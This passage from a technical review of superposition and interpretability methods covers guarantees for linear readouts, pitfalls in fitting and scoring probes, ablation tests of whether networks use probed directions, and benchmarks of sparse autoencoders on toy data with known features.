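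A requirement between these two is that all the features come out right at once, but only with high probability. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves such a guarantee for random directions of length one. The set of k active features is fixed before the directions are drawn, and the features' values are at most 1 in absolute value and independent of the directions. If there is no noise and each feature is read along its own direction, all the errors are below ε with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

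m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

The required width is now proportional to k instead of k². With random directions, the interference from different features partly cancels, and the probability that it exceeds ε in absolute value for a given feature is at most 2 exp(−mε²/(2k)). Summing this bound over all n features gives the result. The worst-case proof can't rely on this cancellation, because it must cover inputs whose active features all shift the readout in the same direction.

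These formulas give the following sufficient widths for a million features and a tolerance of 0.5.

| Active features k | Every sparse input | A fixed active set, with probability 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,526 | 765 |
| 10 | 22,105 | 1,529 |
| 50 | 552,620 | 7,646 |

The high-probability width grows with k at about the same rate as the width for basis pursuit, but linear readouts only approximate the feature values, whereas basis pursuit recovers them exactly. Reducing the tolerance for linear readouts from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the required width a hundred times larger. Noise in the hidden activity also adds error that counts toward the tolerance. For the guarantee to hold, the noise in each dimension must shrink in proportion to 1/√(log n) as the number of features n grows.

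Vompa compared a refined estimate of the failure rate with simulations of 40,000 trials per setting. The settings ranged from 512 to 4,096 features, 64 to 512 dimensions and 2 to 24 active features. The estimate got closer to the observed failure rate as failures became rarer. The comparison included only settings with at least 100 failures, so it didn't test failure rates below 0.25%.

This guarantee covers one sparse signal at a time. *Structured random measurements in signal processing* (2014) explains that the matrices that fail can therefore differ from signal to signal. There may be no single matrix that works for all of them. A trained network has only one W, but the guarantee is still useful if W resembles a random draw. If the failure probability is 1% for each active set, at least 90% of random matrices work on at least 90% of the active sets. This holds only if the sets are chosen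 without regard to W, since an attacker who knows W can look for sets on which it fails.

Real networks may not meet these conditions. Training may not produce random directions, and the values of active features may depend on the directions. Vompa therefore calls the connection to language models speculative.

### Storing features and computing new ones

Storing features can take far fewer neurons than computing new ones. Storing N features takes order log N dimensions if the number active at once is fixed. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that more are needed to compute N new features, each the AND of two input features. The same network design must be able to compute any ordered list of N such ANDs, with different weights for each list. The same N pairs can appear in N! different orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(N!)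 bits, which is of order N log N. For a million ANDs, this is about 18 million bits, enough to fill a 1,520 by 1,520 table of 8-bit weights. A network with a fixed number of layers, m neurons per layer and a fixed number of bits per weight holds only order m² bits, so m must be at least of order √(N log N). Adler and Shavit also constructed networks with order √N log N neurons that compute the ANDs without error when at most two inputs are on, so their lower bound is nearly tight. The bound applies to designs that must handle every list, and Shi and colleagues note that a network for one particular function can be smaller.

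## Training probes on the hidden activity

The decoders in the previous section used known or chosen feature directions. Researchers with only a trained network and labelled inputs can instead fit a probe to examples. In a toy model, they can then compare the probe with the true feature directions.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

To fit a probe for feature i, a researcher freezes the network, feeds it many inputs, and records the hidden activity h and the true value x_i for each. A linear probe estimates x_i as v·h + c, using the readout direction v and constant c that minimize the average squared error. For features that are either on or off, researchers often use logistic regression, which converts the same kind of weighted sum into a probability that the feature is on.

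Researchers must score a probe on inputs they didn't use to fit it. A probe with 100 weights, fitted to 200 examples of pure noise, has an R² of about 0.5 on those examples and can't predict new ones at all. In a toy model, the experimenter can always draw fresh inputs for testing. Splitting sequences into training and test data takes more care. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks to track a changing state while reading a sequence, and probed for that state at every position. Jiang set aside whole sequences for testing, so that no position from a test sequence appeared in the training data.

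Most probes also have a penalty on large weights. In one of Jiang's layers, too strong a penalty reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.418. The penalty can also distort comparisons between networks. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) probed an untrained vision network for the positions of objects in an image. The probe's R² was 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with a penalty tuned on the training data.

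Accuracy can be misleading for rare features. If a feature is on 1% of the time, a probe that always predicts "off" is 99% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on inputs with the feature on and its accuracy on inputs with it off, is 50%. When Jiang probed for the number of open brackets in Python code, the two measures differed by as much as 55 percentage points.

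Balanced accuracy and R² can also disagree. The opposite pair h = x_1 − x_2, with each feature equal to 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise, gives these scores for feature 1:

| Decoder | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "off" | 95% | 50% | −0.05 |
| Best linear probe | 99.75% | 97.5% | 0.50 |
| ReLU | 99.75% | 97.5% | 0.95 |

If any output above one half counts as "on", the last two decoders make the same mistakes, missing feature 1 only when feature 2 is also on. Their R² values differ because the linear probe's estimates are off by about a half whenever exactly one of the features is on.

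A rare feature also gives the probe few examples to learn from. A feature that is on 0.1% of the time appears about ten times in 10,000 inputs. Researchers can add training inputs where the feature is on, but the test data should keep the feature's original frequency, which affects R².

The last step is to fit the same probe to an untrained network for comparison. In the standard toy model with uncorrelated features, the R² values of the best linear probes add up to exactly m, the number of hidden dimensions, whenever W has rank m. Random starting weights almost always have this rank. With 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, the average R² is therefore 0.25 both before and after training. Training can't raise this average, but it can change which features score well or make features easier for a nonlinear probe to recover.

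### The probe's direction and the feature's direction

The direction that minimises the squared error of a linear probe is

v_i = Cov(h)^(−1) Cov(h, x_i)

Cov(h) is the m-by-m table of covariances between hidden units, and Cov(h, x_i) lists the covariance of each hidden unit with the feature. If the features are independent with equal variance, the first is proportional to the frame operator F = WW^T and the second to W_i, so

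v_i = F^(−1) W_i

For the pentagon, F is 2.5 times the identity matrix, so the probe points along the feature's direction. In general, multiplying by F^(−1) turns the probe away from that direction.

For the two features at 60 degrees, the formula gives the exact readout from the earlier example, v_1 = (1, −0.58), which is 30 degrees from W_1 = (1, 0). Hidden unit 2 doesn't respond to feature 1, but the probe's weight on it is −0.58, which cancels the interference from feature 2. Using the probe's weights to identify the units that respond to feature 1 would therefore wrongly include unit 2.

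The fitted direction also depends on the data. Suppose three features lie at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. If they have equal variance, the probe for feature 1 points along W_1. If feature 2 has ten times the variance of the others and the network's weights stay the same, the probe for feature 1 turns by 25 degrees and ends up nearly at right angles to W_2, because interference from feature 2 is now the largest source of error.

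Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* distinguishes forward models, which describe how underlying factors produce the measurements, from backward models, which predict the factors from the measurements. In a toy model, h = Wx is the forward model and the probe is a backward one. Interpreting the weights of a backward model as a picture of the signal can be severely misleading. According to *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, decoders often give weight to places with no relevant signal in order to cancel correlated noise. Both studies correct for this with a method known as the Haufe transformation, which multiplies the decoder's weights by the covariance of the measurements. For a toy network with uncorrelated features,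 this gives

Cov(h) v_i / Var(x_i) = Cov(h, x_i) / Var(x_i) = W_i

which is exactly the feature direction. For an on-off feature, there is an even simpler way to calculate the same vector: take the average hidden activity when the feature is on and subtract the average when it is off.

If features tend to occur together, the result is W_i plus each of the other directions W_j, added in proportion to the covariance of x_j with x_i. The average activity for "Christmas" in a text network would therefore include some of the direction for "December". Shi and colleagues point out that methods based on averages can also miss a property that changes the spread of the hidden activity but not its mean.

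### When a recoverable feature gets a low score

A linear probe can do badly on a feature that a nonlinear decoder recovers well, as with the opposite pair, where the linear probe's limit is 1/2. A low linear probe score therefore doesn't rule out what Prieto and colleagues call non-linear superposition.

Even "readable by a linear probe" has several meanings. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, separate three of them for on-off features:

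- A feature is *weakly* linearly represented if a threshold on some weighted sum of the hidden activity always separates on from off.
- It is *ε-linearly* represented if some weighted sum, plus a constant, is within ε of the correct value on every input.
- A set of features is *ReLU-linearly* represented if weighted sums followed by a ReLU have a small average squared error, added up over the features.

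When at most one member of the opposite pair is on, the pair meets the first definition, and it meets the third with no error. It meets the second only if ε is above 1/4, because the best straight line fitted to the three possible cases is off by 1/4 in each.

A probe with 100% accuracy doesn't guarantee that the next layer can compute with the feature. If two features are ε-linearly represented with a small enough ε, the next layer can read each with one neuron, and a linear readout of those neurons can then give their AND or OR. But Hänni and colleagues prove that if the features are only weakly represented, there may be no layer that makes their AND linearly separable, because the gap between on and off may be arbitrarily small.

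One remedy is to fit a nonlinear probe as well. Jiang compared the linear probes with small networks with 256 hidden units. In the layers where the linear probes first did well, the nonlinear probes were at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate, but in one early layer they were about six points more accurate. That layer apparently held part of the information in a form that linear probes couldn't decode. However, a flexible probe can also compute something that the network hasn't, such as the XOR of two features that the network only represents separately.

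Linear probes can also appear to succeed because the test data are too similar to the training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three features in two dimensions. The training inputs combine features 1 and 2, or features 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. The probe must predict whether x_1 is above 0.5.

Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart. The readout direction (1, 1/√3) then gives exactly x_1 for the first combination and −x_3 for the second, so a threshold at 0.5 correctly classifies every training input and every held-out input with the same combinations. When features 1 and 3 are on together, however, the readout gives x_1 − x_3. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the cases in which x_1 is above 0.5. The hidden activity still contains the information, because basis pursuit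 recovers all three values exactly if at most two features are on.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same pattern in larger synthetic tests. On new combinations, linear probes were about 83% accurate. A method that learned the feature directions from the data and then searched for a sparse explanation of each input reached 92% accuracy with up to 500 features. Given the true directions, the same kind of search was about 97% accurate, even with 10,000 features. In the largest tests, the learned directions became unreliable, and the method that used them became less accurate than the linear probe.

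### When an untrained network gets a high score

The opposite mistake is to credit training with something that random weights already provide. Hänni and colleagues consider a layer of m ReLU neurons with random, normally distributed input weights and no biases. The inputs are on-off features, and only a few are on at once. They prove that, except with negligible probability, a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of features to within ε once m is of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

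The readout for a pair is simple. It gives a positive weight to each neuron whose two input weights for the pair have the same sign, and an equal negative weight to every other neuron. If the input weights have a standard deviation of 1, the average activations in the two groups are:

| Features on | Same-sign neurons | Opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
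| Either one alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When both features are on, a neuron's two weights add up if they have the same sign and partly cancel if they have opposite signs, so dividing the difference in activity between these two groups of neurons by 0.47 gives the AND on average. With 1,000 neurons and both features on, the typical random error is about 0.13, and it shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons. A layer with 200 inputs has 19,900 pairs of inputs, and the same 1,000 neurons can be used to estimate the AND of every pair, even though nobody trained the layer to compute any of them.

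These errors are small compared with the difference between 0 and 1, but they can produce a poor R². If each feature is on 1% of the time, the AND of two independent features is 1 on one input in 10,000, so its variance is about 0.0001. An error of 0.13 on most inputs would make R² strongly negative. Whether a random layer "represents" the AND therefore depends on whether the criterion is a bounded error or a high R².

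Shi and colleagues conclude that a successful AND probe may detect functions available in any random layer. A good score still shows that the information is readable. To attribute that readability to training, a researcher needs to show that the probe scores higher on the trained network than on an untrained one of the same size.

### Predicting the hidden activity from the features

Kutluozen and colleagues studied a case where even that comparison fails, because both networks score perfectly. Their simulation has two features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so they are almost never zero. A fixed random formula turns the features into 256 cosines, which are the network's input, and a linear function of the two features accounts for only 25% of their variance. The network passes the cosines through a layer of ReLU neurons and then a linear layer of the same width, whose output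 is the hidden activity.

The researchers left some networks at their random starting weights and trained others for 2,000 steps, together with a linear readout, to output the two features. Half of the training setups used weight decay. The researchers varied the width from 4 to 1,024, fitted linear probes on 8,000 inputs and tested them on 2,000 others.

The probes did poorly in narrow random networks, but by a width of about 100 their R² was close to 1, the same as in trained networks. This agrees with a theorem about random features, which the paper restates. If a target varies smoothly enough with the input, a linear readout of random functions of the input can approximate it, and the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of functions.

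The researchers then reversed the prediction. They used a linear function of the features to predict the whole vector h and calculated

R²_rev = 1 − (average |h − predicted h|²) / (average |h − mean h|²)

This measures how much of the variation in the hidden activity the features account for. At a width of 1,024, the results were:

| Network | R², features from hidden activity | R², hidden activity from features |
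|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random | about 1 | about 0.2 |

The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose two dimensions of a hidden layer hold the features exactly and 98 others hold unrelated quantities with the same variance. A linear probe ignores the other 98 and achieves an R² of 1, but the reverse R² is 0.02 because the features account for only 2 of the 100 units of variance.

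Plots of the activity showed the same difference. In the network trained with weight decay, the hidden activity lay almost on a flat plane, and the two directions of greatest variance accounted for 99.6% of the total. In the random network, the top two directions accounted for 25%, and the activity formed a saddle-shaped surface. The linear probe works on both because it does not use the direction in which the saddle bends.

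Kutluozen and colleagues had expected weight decay to help. Reading a feature from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, which weight decay penalizes, so training should move the features to directions with more variance. The results fit this explanation, but the penalty applied to all the weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the readout's role.

As a second check, the researchers fitted probes to inputs whose two features lay within 0.8 of the origin and tested them on inputs farther out. Probes on trained networks did almost perfectly. Probes on random networks did worse at small and moderate widths but caught up in wide networks. This test requires no assumption about how much of the variance belongs to the features, but at large widths it distinguishes trained from random networks less clearly than the reverse score does.

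### Where the reverse score misleads

The simulation has up to 1,024 dimensions for two features, whereas superposition involves more features than dimensions. In the standard toy model, h equals Wx exactly, so predicting h from all the features always gives a reverse R² of 1. This holds whether the weights are trained, random, or give every feature the same direction, so the score can't distinguish a good arrangement from a useless one.

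Using one feature at a time doesn't solve this. With 1,000 equally active features stored as 500 opposite pairs, each feature accounts for 0.1% of the variance of h, so its reverse R² is 0.001. Yet a ReLU decoder recovers each feature with an R² of 0.95 when features are on 5% of the time. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the score undervalues features that are sparse, have low variance or share dimensions.

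They suggest comparing the score with the highest value it could reach. For r features, this maximum is the share of h's variance that lies in the r directions along which h varies most. The correction is useful, but a feature in superposition still scores below this maximum. In the pentagon, one feature has a reverse R² of 0.2 and the maximum is 0.5, which gives a ratio of 0.4. This equals the feature's dimensionality, so here the corrected score measures how much the feature shares its space rather than how well a decoder can recover it.

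Features stored on curves also score badly. Suppose a feature x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the network stores it as a point on a circle:

h = (cos 2πx, sin 2πx)

The angle determines x exactly, except that 0 and 1 have the same angle. But the best linear probe has an R² of only 0.61, and the reverse R² is 0.30. If the experimenter lists cos 2πx and sin 2πx as the features instead, both scores are 1. The network is the same in both cases, so a low score may mean only that the experimenter described the feature in a different form from the one the network uses. For example, the embeddings of the network that added numbers on a 113-hour clock held the cosine and sine of an angle.

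Tests of pretrained vision networks on standard image collections showed the same dependence. In two of six comparisons, changing how properties such as shape and position were turned into numbers changed whether the trained or the untrained network had the higher reverse R². On two of the collections, probes worked better on a trained network than on its untrained version, but the trained network had the lower reverse R². The untrained network's activity varied along only a few directions, so a few properties could account for more of it. A high reverse R² therefore does not prove learning either. In the simulation, a purely linear projection of the cosines reached 0.90, compared with 0.78 for the network trained without weight decay.

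### Reading only the signs

A much cruder decoder than a linear probe can sometimes detect features. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) propose reading only whether each hidden unit is positive or negative. They use examples to find a pattern of signs associated with a feature, then score a new input by the fraction of hidden units whose signs match the pattern.

They developed the method for language models but also tried it on five standard ReLU networks with 20 to 200 features. The networks with five hidden dimensions stored 16 or 17 features, and those with 20 stored 41 to 46. Sign matching detected every stored feature in four of the networks and 15 of 17 in the fifth. Projecting the hidden activity onto each feature's own direction detected the same number in each network.

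| Features n, dimensions m | Stored | Detected from signs | R², full activity | R², signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 5 | 16 | 16 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 40, 5 | 16 | 16 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 100, 5 | 17 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 100, 20 | 41 | 41 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 200, 20 | 46 | 46 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

For the last column, the researchers kept the sign of each hidden unit's activation, replaced its size with that unit's average, and passed the result through the network's own output layer. The R² values fell to between 0.43 and 0.63. Signs can show which feature is on, but a feature produces the same signs at 0.2 as at 0.9.

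The success is less surprising than it sounds because when a single positive feature is on, h is a positive multiple of W_i, so its signs match those of W_i. This is true even if W_i is a random direction, and five dimensions allow 32 sign patterns, enough to give each of 16 features its own. Nalagatla and colleagues report untrained controls only for language models, where at most 11 of 175 concepts passed their detection threshold, compared with nearly all in the trained versions. Without the same control for the toy networks, the result shows that signs are enough to detect the stored features, but not that training is the reason.

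The toy result also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the hidden space changes the signs of individual units but leaves the standard network's outputs the same. If a feature's direction lies exactly along one axis, the feature contributes nothing to the other units, so their signs depend entirely on other features. Each network in the test was trained from a single random starting point, so it is unclear how much the detection rate would vary across starting points.

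### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe can read a feature that the rest of the network ignores. A common test is to delete the probe's direction from the hidden activity, let the network continue, and see whether it does worse. If u is the probe's direction, rescaled to length one, the network continues with

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Researchers often take a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the network needs the feature, and a small loss as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the feature.

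Jiang checked this by fitting a new probe to h′. The test used five kinds of network, including transformers and recurrent networks, each with four random starting points. The networks had four layers and 128 hidden dimensions. The task was to compute, at each position in a sequence, whether the number of 1s so far was odd, how a series of swaps and rotations had rearranged three objects, or how deeply the brackets were nested.

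On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced a network's accuracy by nearly a third, yet a refitted probe was still 100% accurate in the transformer's first layer. On the other two tasks, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by less than 5%, and the information was also still there. The refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of its original value in 58 of 60 runs across all tasks and networks.

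Jiang's explanation starts with a network that stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, deleting its direction leaves (0, y). This doesn't erase y, since a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The network fails if its later layers also read the first copy, but works as before if they read the second.

Information can survive even without a second copy, because the probe's direction differs from the feature's. For the two features at 60 degrees, deleting v_1 leaves a single number, x_1/2 + x_2. The original probe then always gives zero, but a refitted linear probe has an R² of 0.2. If each feature is either 0 or 1, a nonlinear probe can still recover x_1 perfectly, since the four possible inputs give 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Deleting W_1 instead leaves only a multiple of x_2, so nothing about x_1 remains. More generally, deleting the direction of Cov(h,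 x_i) makes the hidden activity's covariance with the feature zero, so no linear least-squares probe can beat guessing the mean. Jiang deleted the probes' directions, so the experiments don't show how the networks would respond to this alternative.

As a control on the bracket task, Jiang deleted random directions along which the hidden activity varied about as much as it did along the probe's direction. These deletions removed at most 0.4% of above-chance accuracy, so the loss of activity does not fully explain the damage from deleting the probe's direction. The network relied on that direction, even though the information was also available elsewhere.

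Another control is to measure how much the hidden activity varies along the probe's direction. Researchers often rescale every hidden unit to the same variance before fitting a probe, then convert the weights back. This gives extra weight to units that hardly vary, so the activity may barely vary along the final direction. In one larger pretrained network, activity varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and deleting the probe's direction had almost no effect. That result can't show whether the network needed the feature. Jiang also stresses that the probe and the deletion must act on the same activity. Some software returns the activity from one step before or after the point where the researcher intervenes.

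To remove more of the information, Jiang repeatedly fit a probe, deleted its direction, and fit another to what remained, stopping when probes did no better than chance or 100 directions had been deleted. Deleting that many directions would harm almost any network, so Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. The losses below are fractions of the network's accuracy above chance, averaged over four runs.

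| Task and network | Directions deleted | Refitted probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss, probes' directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Odd or even, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Odd or even, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Three objects, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 (0.17) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

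In the first and fourth rows, deleting the probes' directions left probes unable to read the state and the networks hardly able to do the task, while deleting random directions did almost no harm. This is good evidence that the networks needed something in the probes' directions. In the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, a refitted probe was still 86% accurate, so the network failed at the task even though much of the information remained. The bracket result is hard to interpret because deleting 100 random directions out of 128 was also very harmful. The difference was much clearer when only 32 were deleted, with losses of 0.83 for the probes' directions and 0.04 for random ones.

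The second row averages very different runs. In one, 23 deletions reduced the probe's accuracy to 51%, but the network still solved the task well. It evidently didn't depend on a linearly readable copy of the answer in that layer. It may have used a nonlinear copy, which this procedure doesn't remove, or information from elsewhere.

After deleting directions from the hidden activity, researchers can train a new probe to test whether the feature is still linearly readable. If the new probe succeeds, a drop in task performance shows only that the network depends on the deleted directions, and the absence of a drop doesn't show that the network can do without the feature. If the new probe fails, the effect on performance is evidence about whether the network uses the feature's linearly readable information, provided that random deletions of the same size do little harm. Even then, performance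 may drop because the deleted directions also carried other quantities that the network needed.

Inserting activity can answer a question that deletion leaves open, as the code-swap test did in the 50-neuron network. Jiang copied the hidden activity at one position in the second-to-last layer of a pretrained 24-layer Mamba network and inserted it while the network processed a different sequence. On the odd-or-even task, this restored 97.5% of the difference in the network's output score for the original answer. Deleting any single probe direction in that network had no clear effect on the same task.

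## Recovering the feature directions without being told them

Researchers can't label a probe's training examples with everything a large network might represent, so they want methods that find feature directions from the hidden activity alone. They can test such a method on toy data, where the true directions are the known columns of W. The experimenter gives the method many samples of h = Wx, but neither W nor x, and compares the directions it returns with the true ones. The comparison must ignore order and length, because renumbering the features, or doubling W_i while halving x_i, leaves the hidden activity unchanged.

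### The sparse autoencoder

Most blind tests use a sparse autoencoder, which in its basic form works as follows:

1. A layer of units, usually more than the m hidden dimensions, reads the hidden activity. Unit j computes z_j = ReLU(u_j·h + c_j), where u_j and c_j are learned.
2. The autoencoder rebuilds the activity as ĥ = Σ_j z_j d_j, where each unit has its own learned direction d_j of length one.
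3. Training minimises the average of |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_j z_j. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to use few active units for each input.
4. After training, the directions d_j are the proposed feature directions, and the activations z_j are the proposed feature values.

The penalty also makes the values too small. If the activity has length 2 along a unit's direction and λ = 1, the unit minimises (2 − z)² + z, which gives z = 1.5 instead of 2. Later designs control sparsity differently. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each input, while BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU gives each unit a learned threshold. Matryoshka autoencoders also require smaller subsets of the units to reconstruct the activity by themselves.

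### Scoring the recovered directions

The usual score is the mean max cosine similarity. For each true direction, it takes the highest cosine with any recovered direction, then averages over the n features:

(1/n) Σ_i max_j (W_i·d_j) / (|W_i| |d_j|)

A score of 1 means every true direction appears among the recovered ones. But the score ignores recovered directions that are not the best match for any feature, and one recovered direction can be the best match for several features.

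*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses two further scores. The first is the highest average cosine, ignoring signs, that can be reached by pairing each recovered direction with a different true direction. The second, uniqueness, matches each unit to its closest true direction and is the number of different features matched divided by the number of units. The table compares the three scores for two features with directions 60 degrees apart.

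| Recovered directions | Mean highest cosine | One-to-one cosine | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_1 and W_2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W_1 three times, W_2 once | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| W_1 only | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| One direction halfway between them | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1 |
| The halfway direction and one perpendicular to it | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.5 or 1, depending on ties |

In the second row, only uniqueness shows the duplicates. The usual score also ranks the fourth row above the third, even though the third contains one correct direction and the fourth contains none. The one-to-one score averages over the smaller of the two sets, so a method that finds one feature and misses the other still gets a perfect score.

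Directions can also score well by chance. In a plane, a randomly placed feature has an average cosine of about 0.97 with the closest of eight evenly spaced directions, even though those directions were chosen without looking at any data. In 256 dimensions, the same average is only about 0.19 when 512 random directions are compared with another 512. A score should therefore be compared with a random baseline that has the same number of directions and dimensions.

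### The first test, in 2022

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge introduced this score and ran an early blind test at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Their *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) used 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. On average, about five features were active at once, with values between 0 and 1. Some features were active more often than others, and some tended to occur together. They generated the activity directly from these directions instead of training a toy network to produce it.

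The autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely when the penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3, although the researchers had thought it might reconstruct the activity well without finding them. Recovery stayed high when the autoencoder had up to eight times as many units as there were features, but larger autoencoders needed stronger penalties. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder reconstructed the activity well but recovered the directions poorly.

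The researchers also looked for ways to choose the settings without knowing the true features. For example, they trained autoencoders of different sizes and checked whether they found the same directions, since autoencoders that missed the true features would probably find different wrong ones. This worked on the toy data, but on a small language model, autoencoders of different sizes often found quite different directions. Sharkey later suspected that the researchers had not trained those autoencoders for long enough.

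### Why good reconstruction can come with wrong directions

Suppose a network stores four features in a plane as two opposite pairs along the axes. An autoencoder with four ReLU units could have the same arrangement turned by 45 degrees. If each unit reads and writes along its own direction, the autoencoder reconstructs every point in the plane exactly, because any point is the sum of its components along two perpendicular lines. But the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest autoencoder direction is only 0.71.

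The two solutions can have different sparsity penalties. When one feature is on at value 1, the correct directions need one unit at 1, while the turned ones need two units at 0.71, a total of 1.41.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied autoencoders without this penalty in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They state that the true directions are the unique optimum when features are extremely sparse, no two directions have a positive overlap, and the autoencoder has as many units as there are features. The turned pairs are a counterexample for ReLU units, but a TopK rule that allows only one active unit would exclude them.

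Even with the right directions, an autoencoder can return the wrong values. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, two features with opposite directions have values of 1.0 and 0.8. As in the standard network, they come out as 0.2 and 0, yet these values reconstruct the hidden activity perfectly. When the recovered directions equal the true ones, the reconstruction error is

|W(x − z)|²

where z is the list of recovered values. Mistakes that cancel in the hidden activity therefore cost nothing. In the example, both features come out 0.8 too low, and the two mistakes cancel. As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to reconstruction errors in dimensions that mix more features.

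A sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong directions. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions, each feature has value 1 when it is on, and "golden retriever" is never on without "dog". An autoencoder that uses the true directions represents a golden retriever with two active units and a total activation of 2. If it replaces the "golden retriever" direction with the direction halfway between the two, it can represent a golden retriever with one unit at 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, but the "dog" unit stays off for golden retrievers. This failure is known as feature absorption.

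The features "dog" and "golden retriever" describe the hidden activity in this example just as well as "golden retriever" and "any other dog" do. Feature directions are identifiable only if the data and the stated assumptions leave one possible answer, apart from order, sign and scale.

Theorists have proved that features are identifiable under various assumptions. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) shows that, for one class of trained networks, sparse coding can recover individual features if they are sparse enough and no small set of their directions is linearly dependent. Without sparsity, its theory for networks with enough dimensions identifies the features only up to an arbitrary linear transformation, so their individual directions remain unknown. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a particular training procedure, which adapts the units' biases, recovers all the features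 under a stated statistical model of the activity. Neither result guarantees that an ordinary autoencoder will succeed on data that violate these assumptions.

### Harder tests with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) made the blind test much harder. The researchers placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once. They gave the autoencoders 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units, so neither setting was a source of error. They counted a feature as recovered if its highest cosine was above 0.8.

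Explained variance is an R² for the whole hidden activity. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active units for each input allows fewer alternative solutions.

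When the features' frequencies were very uneven, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Missing a rare feature adds little to an autoencoder's average reconstruction error.

Interference partly explains the contrast with 2022. In Conjecture's data, the typical interference in a readout along a feature's own direction is about 0.08. With 20 features active at value 1 in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.45. Roughly 40 inactive features would then have readouts above 1, twice the number of active features. Korznikov and colleagues' test is therefore hard even for an autoencoder that starts with the right directions. Their results show that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs respectably while almost completely failing to recover the feature directions,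 but not how often this happens on easier data.

They also trained autoencoders on language models while keeping the directions d_j close to their random starting values. These did nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders on several common tests, including tests of how well people or models could interpret the units. This shows that good scores on these tests don't guarantee that an autoencoder has recovered the true directions, though it doesn't measure recovery itself, because the true directions in a language model are unknown.

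Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added structure that the random data lacked. Their benchmark has 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at once. Many features belong to hierarchies like the dog example, and some tend to occur together. The autoencoders have only 4,096 units because researchers expect autoencoders for language models to have fewer units than the model has features. The shortage of units makes them more likely to mix features, so imperfect recovery is partly a result of the design.

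The researchers tested five kinds of autoencoder. Besides comparing directions, they used the F1 score to measure how well each unit's activity matched the presence of its closest feature. F1 combines the share of the unit's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that the unit detects. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best directions and the highest F1, about 0.88, despite relatively poor reconstruction. Probes trained on the true labels reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so a linear readout could recover information that the autoencoders missed.

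Matching-pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the activity best, but their directions matched the features poorly and their F1 scores were poor. They choose units one at a time, subtracting each unit's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, these autoencoders explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. They were using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activity.

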